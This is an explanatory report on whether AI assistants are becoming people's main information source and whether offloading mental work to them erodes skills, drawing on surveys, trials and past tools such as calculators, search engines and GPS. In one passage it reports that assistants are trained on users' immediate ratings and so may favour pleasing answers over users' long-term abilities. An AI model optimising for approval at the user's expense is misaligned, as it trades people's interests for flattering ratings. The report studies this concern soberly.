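# Language models as the main channel for information and thought, and what this does to human thinking

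## What is the worry about thinking through language models?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it write text. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI system that runs on a language model. The user makes a request in ordinary language and gets a reply in fluent prose. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people now use generative AI in some form. Part of what they ask for is mental work they would otherwise have done themselves.

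Critics worry that people who habitually think through language models will lose the ability to reason and imagine unaided, or never acquire it, and that societies' shared knowledge will shrink as a result. Similar worries are old (Plato's Socrates said that writing would make learners forgetful), and this one applies even if assistants do their job well. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that assistants lighten users' mental load, speed up their work and let them explore half-formed ideas without being judged. But they worry that the same relief from effort may harm people later.

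### How an assistant differs from a search engine

A search engine returns a list of pages, and the user decides which to open, notices where they disagree and puts an answer together. An assistant usually returns one finished answer. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an answer contains choices about what to include and which perspective to stress, and that the user cannot see what it leaves out. The paper contrasts this with older software such as the spreadsheet, which does arithmetic for its user but keeps the assumptions visible as formulas, whereas an assistant tends to combine the intermediate steps into a single response. The paper also argues that the conversational form discourages challenge, because assistants rarely signal that a reply is open to dispute and often end by offering a choice of next requests.

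Assistants also do more kinds of work than search engines, which only find material. They can reason through a problem, draft a letter and recommend a decision. The amount of this work that people hand over varies greatly. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give the example of a student with a maths problem, who might let the assistant submit the answer, read through its solution, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. The same tool leaves the student a different amount of work in each case. Assistants can therefore be divided into answer-giving assistants, which supply the solution, and hint-giving assistants, which supply only prompts, questions or feedback.

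Cash and colleagues also describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic through either Google search or an AI tool, then gave advice to a friend without any technology. The AI users spent less time learning, learned less, and gave shorter, less distinctive advice. Melumad and Yun attribute this to searchers having to open links and summarise across sources, while the AI did the summarising for its users.

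### The argument in five steps

Critics state the worry in many forms. Laid out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Assistants become the main channel, the route by which most people first and usually get information or work through a problem.
2. People hand over mental work to assistants and check little of what comes back.
3. Abilities that people stop practising weaken, and abilities that they never practise do not form.
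4. These individual losses add up to a loss for society.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

Any one of the five steps could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together only about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But there could be harm even if only some of the steps are true. If students fail to learn to write, that matters even if they can catch up later and society as a whole is no worse off.

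Whether assistants are the main channel depends on how often people consult them first, for which kinds of question, and how often they then go to a second source. The number of people with an assistant on their phone doesn't show this, because a billion users might still turn first to search engines, books or colleagues.

Handing over mental work is called cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as using physical action to reduce a task's mental demands. Examples include tilting one's head to view a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. By this definition, offloading is ordinary and mostly harmless. The second step of the argument requires that people also hand over their judgement and accept the result without examining it. To test whether they do, researchers have to watch people work with an assistant, preferably one with planted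 errors, and count how many of the errors people accept. Conversation logs are a poor substitute because they record what a user asked for but seldom show whether the user checked the answer.

Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard stress that the loss is also partial. A person fails to form a skill when a tool does the work during the period in which they would have learned it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the medical terms for these two problems, "deskilling" and "never-skilling", and with a third term, "mis-skilling", for when a clinician learns a skill wrongly from an AI system's mistakes. To show deskilling, researchers must measure experienced people before and after a period of using the tool. Showing that a skill never formed requires a comparison between learners who had the tool and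 learners who did not.

Cash and colleagues expect offloading to undermine skills, which are learned behaviours such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. They doubt that it will do the same to basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Decades of attempts to train those abilities have mostly improved performance only on the trained task, and they reason that abilities so hard to improve may also be hard to weaken. This is an argument by analogy, and they note that schooling does seem to improve basic abilities modestly, so years of offloading in early childhood might weaken them.

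A loss of skill among individuals does not necessarily harm society. Most people in rich countries cannot grow their own food, but they eat well because enough specialists can. If most people lose a skill, the damage may be small as long as the right people keep it. But a society could also lose something that no individual loses, for instance if everyone's writing improved but became alike. Denton and colleagues describe another possible harm. General knowledge accumulates partly as a by-product of individual learning, and researchers speculate that people who get answers on demand will both learn less and add less to the knowledge available to others. Sourati, whose research USC Dornsife describes, argues that even people who never use an assistant will come under pressure to talk and reason like the users around them. Assessing these effects requires measuring how much people contribute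 to public forums and reference works, how varied their ideas are, and how many experts a profession trains, because tests of individuals cannot settle whether society is harmed.

The claim that the effects would be irreversible depends on a feedback loop. In Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij describes a "downward spiral" in which people lose expertise, become worse at spotting a chatbot's errors, and so have less basis for doing without it. Ghosh and colleagues add institutional causes, since employers require the tools and investment goes into the infrastructure behind them. Researchers could test the claim by taking assistants away and measuring how long skills take to recover, and by checking whether schools and professions still employ people who can teach the lost skills.

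### Performance and learning

The main support for the third step is a distinction much older than AI, between learning and performance. Soderstrom and Bork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that a teacher can observe during practice or just after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets a person still do the thing later and in new circumstances. Either can occur without the other. Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze daily for 17 days and gave one group no food until day 11. Until then, these rats made about as many errors as rats that never got food. Once food appeared, their errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had always received it, because they had been learning the maze all along.

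The opposite case, in which performance rises but learning does not, is the one that matters for assistants. Suppose a student asks an assistant to improve an essay on photosynthesis and gets a higher mark, but can explain photosynthesis no better than before. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports a trial of 117 people by Yizhou Fan (a different Fan) and colleagues. ChatGPT raised essay scores, but the researchers detected no difference in how much participants learned or could apply elsewhere.

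Fan writes the distinction in symbols. *Y* is the immediate output, such as the essay, and it reflects assisted performance when the person uses the tool. *K₀* is what the person can do without the tool at the outset, and *K₁* is what they can do without it after a period of use. Learning is the change between the two, Δ*K* = *K₁* − *K₀*. Measuring *Y* does not reveal this change, however good the essay is.

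The usual explanation for why help during practice can reduce learning is the idea of desirable difficulties, which the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork have developed since the 1990s. Some conditions that make practice harder and slower also make its results last longer. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people practised formulas for the volumes of unfamiliar solids, either one formula at a time or in mixed order. The mixed group did worse during practice, but a week later it solved 63 per cent of new problems, against 20 per cent for the other group.

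The Bjorks explain such results by distinguishing retrieval strength, which is how easily something comes to mind now, from storage strength, which is how firmly it is embedded among the other things a person knows. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength. Recalling something increases its storage strength, and does so more when recall is hard. So if you look up an answer you could have worked out, you "rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity", as the Bjorks put it. They published that sentence more than a decade before ChatGPT, but it closely fits the use of an assistant that gives answers.

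A difficulty helps only a learner who can overcome it, as Bjork and Bjork (2020) insist in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, and critics of AI sometimes forget this limit on the theory. A beginner with no idea how to start gains little from being stuck, so less help is not always better, and the right amount falls as the learner improves. The theory also implies that a lapsed skill should return faster than a novice could build it, because storage strength speeds relearning. If this also holds for the skills people now hand over to AI assistants, adults who have lost a skill are in a better position than children who never formed it.

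People are bad at noticing any of this in themselves. When Kornell and Bjork taught participants to recognise painters' styles, most learned better from examples that mixed the painters, but most believed they had learned better from examples grouped by painter. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper, suggests that AI users may likewise fail to notice their skills declining, because their results stay good.

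### How to read the trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the assistant. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference between them comes either from the assistant or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. Surveys that compare heavy and light users at one moment can't isolate the assistant's effect in this way, because people who already dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews such surveys and concludes that they associate heavier AI use with lower critical-thinking scores but don't establish that anyone's skill declined.

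Randomly assigning people access to an assistant does not randomise how they use it. Some ask for explanations and others for answers. If those who ask for explanations later do better, it may be because they were keener students from the start. Fan makes this point about several of the best-known experiments.

Researchers usually report results as an effect size, written *d* or given in standard deviations:

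*d* = (average score with the assistant − average score without it) ÷ typical spread of individual scores

The division makes results from tests with different scales comparable. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, reports trials with 1,222 participants in all and found an effect on later unassisted work that Fan gives as about −0.42. On an exam where scores typically spread 10 points around the average, that is a drop of about four points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had used the assistant would rank about 34th from the bottom among 100 who had not. Contractor and Reyes, in a trial of 211 people that Fan also reports, found a gain of 0.27, which would put the average user about 61st. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the rule ignores time. A large effect an hour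 after practice may be gone in a week, and a small one that recurs every month may build up. A percentage fall in marks is a different measure and is not directly comparable with *d*.

Small trials can miss real effects, so finding "no detectable difference" does not mean there is none. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21 per cent had the statistical power that the reviewers treated as a minimum. Long trials are even rarer. The neuroscientist Sam Gilbert told Nautilus that researchers would struggle to find a comparison group that does not use chatbots, and that denying people a technology for years would be unethical.

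### Who presses the worry and who doubts it

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI safety researchers have overlooked deskilling and addiction to AI systems. They searched the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss work that uses other words, and psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere, so the count is evidence of neglect within one field but doesn't show how large the danger is. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, say one reason for the danger is that developers train assistants partly on users' immediate ratings. A user who has just saved an hour will rate the answer highly, regardless of how it affects their abilities over a year. Olivia Guest and van Rooij go further and deny that current chatbots bring any tangible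 benefit to offset the harm.

Gilbert, the most direct of the doubters, calls the evidence for "digital dementia", the idea that reliance on technology causes cognitive decline, "extremely weak". He warns that brain recordings of people using AI show how they approached one task, not whether AI does lasting damage. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* reports that Nataliya Kosmyna, whose brain-recording study set off many of the alarming headlines, has also rejected the "brain rot" reading of it. But Gilbert does not dismiss the worry about learners. On BOLD's education podcast, in *EdTechnical Series 5 Episode 1*, he said that people need to build foundational abilities first and that offloading becomes very useful afterwards.

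Others accept that assistants can deskill people but dispute the cause. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) attributes deskilling to unstructured delegation, in which people hand over work with no plan for continuing to use their own judgement, and recommends redesigning how people and assistants work together. A more radical doubt comes from the extended mind thesis, the philosophical view that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking. Its supporters can ask why a test without the assistant should count as the true measure of what a person can do.

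## How far have language models become people's main source of information?

The critics first claim that assistants are becoming the main channel for information. To test this, researchers have to measure separately how many people use assistants, how many use them to get information, whether those people use other sources less, and whether anyone relies on assistants alone.

### Use, and use for information

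The fullest recent figures come from *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), the third in a yearly series from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. In August and September 2026, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of nine countries: Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the UK and the US. The trends in the table leave out Australia, Finland and Norway because they did not take part in all three years. The 2024 figure for weekly use comes from the previous edition, *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025).

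| Share of respondents, six-country average | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a standalone AI system weekly | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use one daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used AI to get news in the past week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Nielsen, writing on his own site, notes that assistants reached half the population of these countries in under four years, much faster than the internet and faster than smartphones, at least judging by the US record. Use for information has grown even faster than use in general. Of the 51 per cent of respondents who use assistants weekly, about three in four (38 per cent of all respondents) now use them to get information. But the other 62 per cent had not done so in the previous week, so an assistant can hardly be their main channel for information. The true share is probably higher, because an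 online survey leaves out people who are offline.

"Getting information" is also a broad category, which Simon (2026) breaks down for the same six countries in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. In the past week, 24 per cent had used AI to research a topic, 20 per cent to get advice and 18 per cent to answer factual questions. People used to research topics and check facts with a search engine, but much of the advice they got came from friends, colleagues or professionals.

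Surveys have measured news more closely than other kinds of information, and assistants are still a marginal source of it. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Digital News Report, which surveys 48 countries, found that 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and that 1 per cent called them their main source of news. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked a different question in August 2026 and got similar results. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 per cent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Only 3 per cent did so often, 65 per cent never did, and 1 per cent named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

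News may be a poor guide to how people get other kinds of information. The Reuters Institute points out that people often come across news on social media while doing something else, whereas they use chatbots for news deliberately. Many chatbot news users seem to be following up stories they already know about. Asking follow-up questions was the most common use (42 per cent of chatbot news users), and a third had asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable. Assistants are much better suited to people who start with a question, such as how to descale a kettle.

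### AI answers inside search engines

Google, Bing and other search engines now show many users a short AI-written summary along with the usual links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of American adults in Pew's August 2026 survey said they came across these summaries at least sometimes. The share who said they saw them often or extremely often rose from 45 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent. Eddy cautions that the summaries may not have spread that fast, because people may have become better at noticing them. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's AI survey, 57 per cent had seen or engaged with AI answers in search during the previous week. That is more than the 51 per cent who use a standalone assistant weekly, though the two averages may cover different sets of countries.

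People see AI answers in search results without choosing to. Someone who distrusts chatbots can avoid opening one, and many do. The Reuters Institute found that countries where people trust chatbots more for news also use them more, and that this relationship is much stronger than it is for social media. People who distrust AI can less easily avoid a summary on a results page they were going to visit anyway. Search is the largest of several places where this happens. Simon and colleagues found that 25 per cent of people had seen AI content through features on their devices and 21 per cent in social media or messaging apps, while 49 per cent had come across an AI feature on a news site or app.

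Built-in AI also makes older survey questions harder to interpret. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports, from the same Pew survey of 5,166 adults, that seven in ten use search engines for news at least some of the time, often to follow up a story or check its accuracy. Ten years ago, that would have meant choosing among links, but some people now read a language model's summary, so a person who says they "just googled it" may not have opened any page.

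A search summary is less of a main source of information than a conversation with an assistant, because the links stay on the page and people may see the summary without reading it or relying on it. Google also turns off its AI Overviews for certain news queries, especially about breaking events, and shows original reporting instead. The Reuters Institute found, however, that the Overviews do appear for searches about the background to the news.

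### Why people use assistants, and whether they trust them

Speed matters far more to users than accuracy. Of the reasons for using AI that Simon reports, faster and easier answers came first, at 64 per cent, followed by being able to ask in ordinary language and reply to the answer, at 56 per cent. Only 21 per cent said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources. (The figures add up to more than 100 because people could give several reasons.)

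Most users trust the answers, though. Across all nine countries, 75 per cent of those who had used AI for factual questions trusted its answers, as did 76 per cent of those who had used it for advice and 72 per cent for news. These figures cover only people who chose to use the tools, and many who distrust them will have stayed away. In the Digital News Report, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, against 17 per cent of non-users. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, or users may have been more trusting to begin with, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which. Simon and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for how many AI tools people had heard of, those who knew more about how AI works used and trusted it slightly less. Knowledge of AI's limitations accounted for the difference.

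People also continue to trust chatbots after encountering some errors. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57 per cent told Pew that they encounter inaccurate information there at least sometimes, according to Haner. A person can reasonably use a fast source that is sometimes wrong, as long as they can tell when an answer needs checking. Surveys of stated trust don't show whether people can tell, or whether they check the answers that need it.

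### Whether other sources lose out

People who use AI for information report using search engines and news less than before, and the drop is larger for search. Simon sees this as a sign that assistants are taking business from search companies as well as publishers. These reports are the most direct evidence that assistants replace other sources rather than just add to them. But they depend on people's own impressions of how their habits have changed, and "less" could mean a little less or almost never.

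Few ChatGPT users have given up search engines. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of them still use Google, according to estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb. It adds that other research finds fewer searches and fewer clicks. Both findings can be true, because someone who goes from ten Google searches a day to four, and takes the other questions elsewhere, is still a Google user. The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't show which source people try first.

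In a British survey reported in Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*, 58 per cent of people who search online said they sometimes begin a query with an AI assistant, but only 18 per cent did so daily. Users also spread their questions among assistants, with weekly users in the Reuters Institute's AI survey turning to about two different systems on average.

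Assistants look smaller still when measured by time. Nielsen calculates that ChatGPT accounts for 1.47 per cent of Americans' online time on desktop computers. It is the only service launched in the 2020s to reach the top ten. The figure leaves out phones, and time is a poor measure of a tool that people value for its speed. An answer that takes 20 seconds to read may replace ten minutes of browsing, which would look like a decline in information-seeking if only minutes were counted.

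### Do people open the sources?

When users read an assistant's answer without opening the pages it drew on, the assistant replaces those pages instead of working partly as a search engine. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original news source. Four per cent said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search and 17 per cent from social media.

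The 4 per cent who say they regularly click through to sources are a share of all respondents in those 27 countries, only 9 per cent of whom use chatbots for news. Roughly two in five of those users therefore say they regularly click through. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4 per cent beside a figure for active chatbot users, which wrongly suggests that only one user in 25 regularly opens a source. However, people who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, and people tend to overstate how diligently they check things. Among ChatGPT users more generally, the share appears to be lower. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, cites a figure of one in four who say they click through to links.

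People who click on links in a chatbot's answer have somewhat different reasons from people who click on search results. Wanting more detail was the most common reason everywhere, given by 51 per cent of chatbot users and 59 per cent of search users. Chatbot users were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about its source. Chatbot answers seem to give people more of the detail they want, so doubt accounts for a larger share of the remaining clicks.

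Records of visits avoid the problem of self-reporting. Nielsen gives figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, for 2,576 news sites in late 2025. Google sent them about 6 billion visits and ChatGPT sent 4.6 million, or one for every 1,300 from Google. Assistants therefore supply very little of the traffic that publishers depend on, though this doesn't show that ChatGPT users rarely click links, since few of them were asking about news. The Nation's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* reports that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33 per cent in the year to November 2025, and by 38 per cent in the US, though it does not attribute the fall to AI alone. When a site loses a visit, it also loses a possible subscriber or, in the case of a reference work such as Wikipedia, a possible contributor.

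### What people ask for

People also use assistants for tasks that search engines don't do, such as writing essays, so the comparison with search covers only part of their use. The best evidence on the rest comes from the companies' own records of conversations. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance, which includes personal advice, ideas and teaching, made up about 29 per cent of ChatGPT messages in 2025, with tutoring alone making up about 10 per cent. Requests for information had grown from 14 to 24 per cent of messages, while writing had fallen from 36 to 24 per cent, though it still accounted for 40 per cent of messages at work. These three categories were still the largest in 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, although requests involving images and other media had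 risen to 7.8 per cent after the company released a new image generator in April.

A large and growing part of ChatGPT use looks like search, but fact-finding is well under half of all use. These shares count messages rather than people, so one person who revises a cover letter 15 times counts as much as 15 people who each ask one question. Total use also grew so quickly that the number of writing requests could have risen even as their share fell.

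OpenAI also sorts messages by intent. A user who is "asking" wants information or clarification, a user who is "doing" wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and a user who is "expressing" shares a view or feeling without wanting anything done. These categories don't separate fact-finding from handing over mental work, because "asking" includes requests for advice that helps the user make a better decision. Someone who wants to know the notice period in a contract and someone who wants to be told whether to sign it are both asking, though the second person may be handing over the whole judgement. The data also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so they understate how much work people delegate.

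People can delegate more to AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. Simon reports that 14 per cent of people in the nine countries had used an agent for a real task in the previous week, another 13 per cent had tried one as an experiment, and 67 per cent had not used one.

### Who is closest to having an assistant as the main channel

The first step of the critics' argument is not yet true of most people or most information. In the six countries with three years of data, most people don't use an assistant for information even weekly, and nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google. The claim is false for news, since only about 1 per cent of people treat chatbots as their main or preferred source. Assistants come closest to being the main channel for everyday questions, research on a topic and personal advice, where the user starts with a question and wants a quick answer.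 Even for these uses, the surveys mostly measure whether people used an assistant, and seldom whether they tried it first. The Reuters Institute did put this second question to people who use chatbots for news, and 24 per cent said chatbots are the first place they go for most things. They make up only about 2 per cent of everyone surveyed, but the true share must be higher, because people who use assistants but not for news weren't asked.

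Young people use generative AI the most. The Reuters Institute found that 59 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 in the six countries used it weekly in 2025, compared with 34 per cent of all adults. In the 2026 Digital News Report, 17 per cent of the youngest group used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 5 per cent of the oldest. This age difference matters because young people are still forming the skills that critics worry about.

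Differences between countries are just as wide. Weekly use of chatbots for news is 14 per cent in South Korea and 12 per cent in Greece, but 6 per cent in the US and 4 per cent in the UK, according to *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026). Most of the recent growth has come from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, where people already got more of their news through online platforms. Much of the research and commentary on this subject comes from Britain and the US, where chatbot use for news is lower than in some other countries.

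Within countries, users tend to be richer and better educated than non-users, and those who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely. So many of the heaviest users now have plenty of other sources and the background to judge an answer. That could change as use spreads. The share of people getting information from AI rose by 13 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 and by 14 the next year. Another rise of that size would take it past half in 2027.

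The answer also depends on whether AI summaries in search count. If they do, language models already reach more than half of people in a typical week, including many who have never opened an assistant. But these people mostly still search as they did before, and now see an AI summary above the links.

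## Did earlier tools that take over mental work weaken people's abilities?

When a tool takes over mental work, a person might lose a piece of information (a friend's phone number), a skill (long division) or a basic ability such as working memory, which keeps a few items in mind for a few seconds. According to BOLD, Gilbert drew a similar distinction on the EdTechnical podcast between losing the information people have offloaded and losing the underlying abilities. People who doubt that assistants will harm thinking often argue that critics feared every earlier medium too, from writing to television, and that the fears came to nothing. Whether that is true depends on which kind of loss the critics feared. Nearly all the evidence of loss concerns information and skills, though the most alarming headlines have been about basic abilities.

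### Writing

The oldest example comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus and promises that it will improve memory. Thamus answers that people will stop exercising their memories because they can rely on written marks instead. He adds that students who read widely without a teacher will seem to know a lot while understanding little. Socrates himself then complains that a reader who asks a text what it means only gets the same words again.

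Thamus was right that writing would weaken at least one skill, the ability to compose long poems while performing them. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who composed epic songs thousands of lines long in this way. Lord argued in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that learning songs word for word from printed books impaired a singer's ability to do this. Few people in literate societies can do it now, and most don't miss it.

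Writing doesn't seem to have changed memory or reasoning in general, for better or worse. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, who learn their own script outside school. Vai readers did better at tasks close to their everyday uses of the script, such as giving clear instructions, but showed no broad change in how they thought.

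Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, points to evidence that writing something down even strengthens memory of it. But people who rely on a note may not remember what it said if they lose it. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told Frankel that someone who writes a shopping list and leaves it at home is worse off than someone who planned to remember the items. Tampering with notes can also create false memories. Researchers at the University of Waterloo had volunteers type out a list of words they were memorising, then secretly added one. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been on the original list.

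### Calculators

Researchers have studied classroom calculators since the 1970s, and several meta-analyses have pooled the results. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 reports in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*. They found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students improved theirs. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, even when students were tested without them.

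A small classroom experiment supports the rule that children should learn arithmetic before they get a calculator. People often cite the meta-analyses for this rule, but those did not test the order directly. In *When Generating Answers Benefits Arithmetic Skill*, Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz (2008) had third graders spend a lesson either working out multiplication answers or reading them off a calculator. Children who knew little multiplication did better afterwards if they had worked the answers out. This advantage was smaller for children who already knew more multiplication.

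Most of the pooled studies covered calculator use in lessons that a teacher had planned. They are good evidence that schools can introduce calculators without harming pupils' arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about children who use a calculator for every sum from the start.

### Search engines

In a much-cited paper in *Science*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) described what became known as the Google effect, in which people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. Participants typed trivia into a computer, such as the dialling code for Antarctica, and remembered more of it when they believed the computer would erase it. When the computer saved the trivia, they often remembered which folder it was in better than the trivia itself. The researchers concluded that people rely on the internet to remember things for them, much as they might rely on a spouse to remember birthdays.

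In another of the paper's experiments, students answered trivia questions and then named the colours of printed words. After hard questions they were slower to name the colours of computer-related words, which Sparrow and colleagues took as a sign that not knowing an answer made people think of the internet. This experiment has failed to replicate twice. According to *Google Effects on Memory*, a page in FORRT's database of replication attempts, Camerer and colleagues tried it in 2018 and got a result in the same direction but so small that luck could easily explain it. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too often and used dated terms. A German team then addressed most of these objections, using new words such as "WLAN", and analysed data from 89 people. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (2020) reports that the data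 were five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

Neither attempt tested memory for saved facts, which is what matters here. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* describes a 2021 study from the University of California, Santa Cruz, that tested this. People remembered less of what the computer saved, but only if a practice round had first shown them that saving worked. The article treats this as a problem for the original finding, because Sparrow's participants had no practice round. But it also makes sense that people would stop trying to remember something only once they trusted the computer to keep it.

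Saving information can also help people remember new material. In experiments by Storm and Stone, students studied one file, saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied a second. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, students remembered more words from the second file when they had saved the first. The benefit disappeared when the researchers told them that the saved file might not be there later. So when people trust that information is saved, they seem to forget it partly to make room for something else.

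Searching can still reduce learning. KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence that the internet is making us dumber* reports another 2021 study, in which some people looked up information with Google and others read it on a screen. The searchers found the right material but learned less of it. Melumad and Yun found that people learned more with Google than with AI, and their explanation was that searchers had to do more of the work. The 2021 study complicates that explanation because it shows that the work of searching doesn't guarantee learning. People may learn less whenever they know they can easily find the answer again. Cash and colleagues add that people who can rely on an external store of information remember less at least partly because they put less effort into learning.

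### Navigation apps

According to Nature, Adrian Ward had driven confidently around Austin, Texas, for nine years, but started getting lost when his phone's map app stopped working. He may have become worse at finding his way in general, which would be a loss of ability, or he may never have learned the streets.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a general loss of spatial memory. They estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 young drivers in Montreal, then had them find objects in virtual mazes without GPS. Drivers with more GPS experience relied less on the positions of landmarks and drew poorer maps of a maze. The correlations were weak, at about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so GPS experience accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

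Thirteen of the drivers were tested again three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some tests, with a correlation of −0.68 on one of them. But only three of the 11 measures showed a statistically significant link with hours of use, and 13 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

A poor sense of direction might also lead people to use GPS more, instead of resulting from it. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than light users did. Their argument works only if people know how well they navigate, but these drivers' ratings were a poor guide to their performance. The ratings had no significant relationship with performance in one maze. In the other, people who rated themselves higher learned the layout faster but did worse on the test that followed.

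*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18. People who used GPS more tended to know slightly less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their sense of direction lower (−0.25). The correlation with wayfinding (planning and following a route) was close to zero, but eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, so they mostly measured how well people navigate with it.

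The findings on environmental knowledge differ by study design. All five studies that correlated people's GPS use with their knowledge found that heavier users knew less. In six experiments, researchers decided who got GPS. Two found that it reduced knowledge of the area, two found an improvement on at least one measure, and two found no difference. Experiments are better at showing cause, but none of these followed people for more than about three months, so they could miss any effect of using GPS for many years. Miola and colleagues also rated 16 of the 23 studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

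Many people use navigation apps in ways that leave them plenty of practice at finding their way. Topete and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, found that people mostly used GPS to check traffic and travel times, and used it less in places they knew well. There is some evidence that people learn less about a route when they follow an app, but no good evidence yet that this damages their ability to learn routes.

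### Autopilots

Airline pilots are highly trained before they hand work to a machine, so they show how automation can affect experts. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and noticing that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

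The researchers had no record of how well the pilots flew before they relied on automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Hand-flying skills may also fade. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' manual control in a simulator, especially of airspeed, was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. But the difference between manual and mental skills matters for assistants, because people use them almost entirely for mental work. The first study also suggests that experts may keep more of their skill if they follow what the machine is doing instead of thinking about something else.

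### Digital technology and ageing

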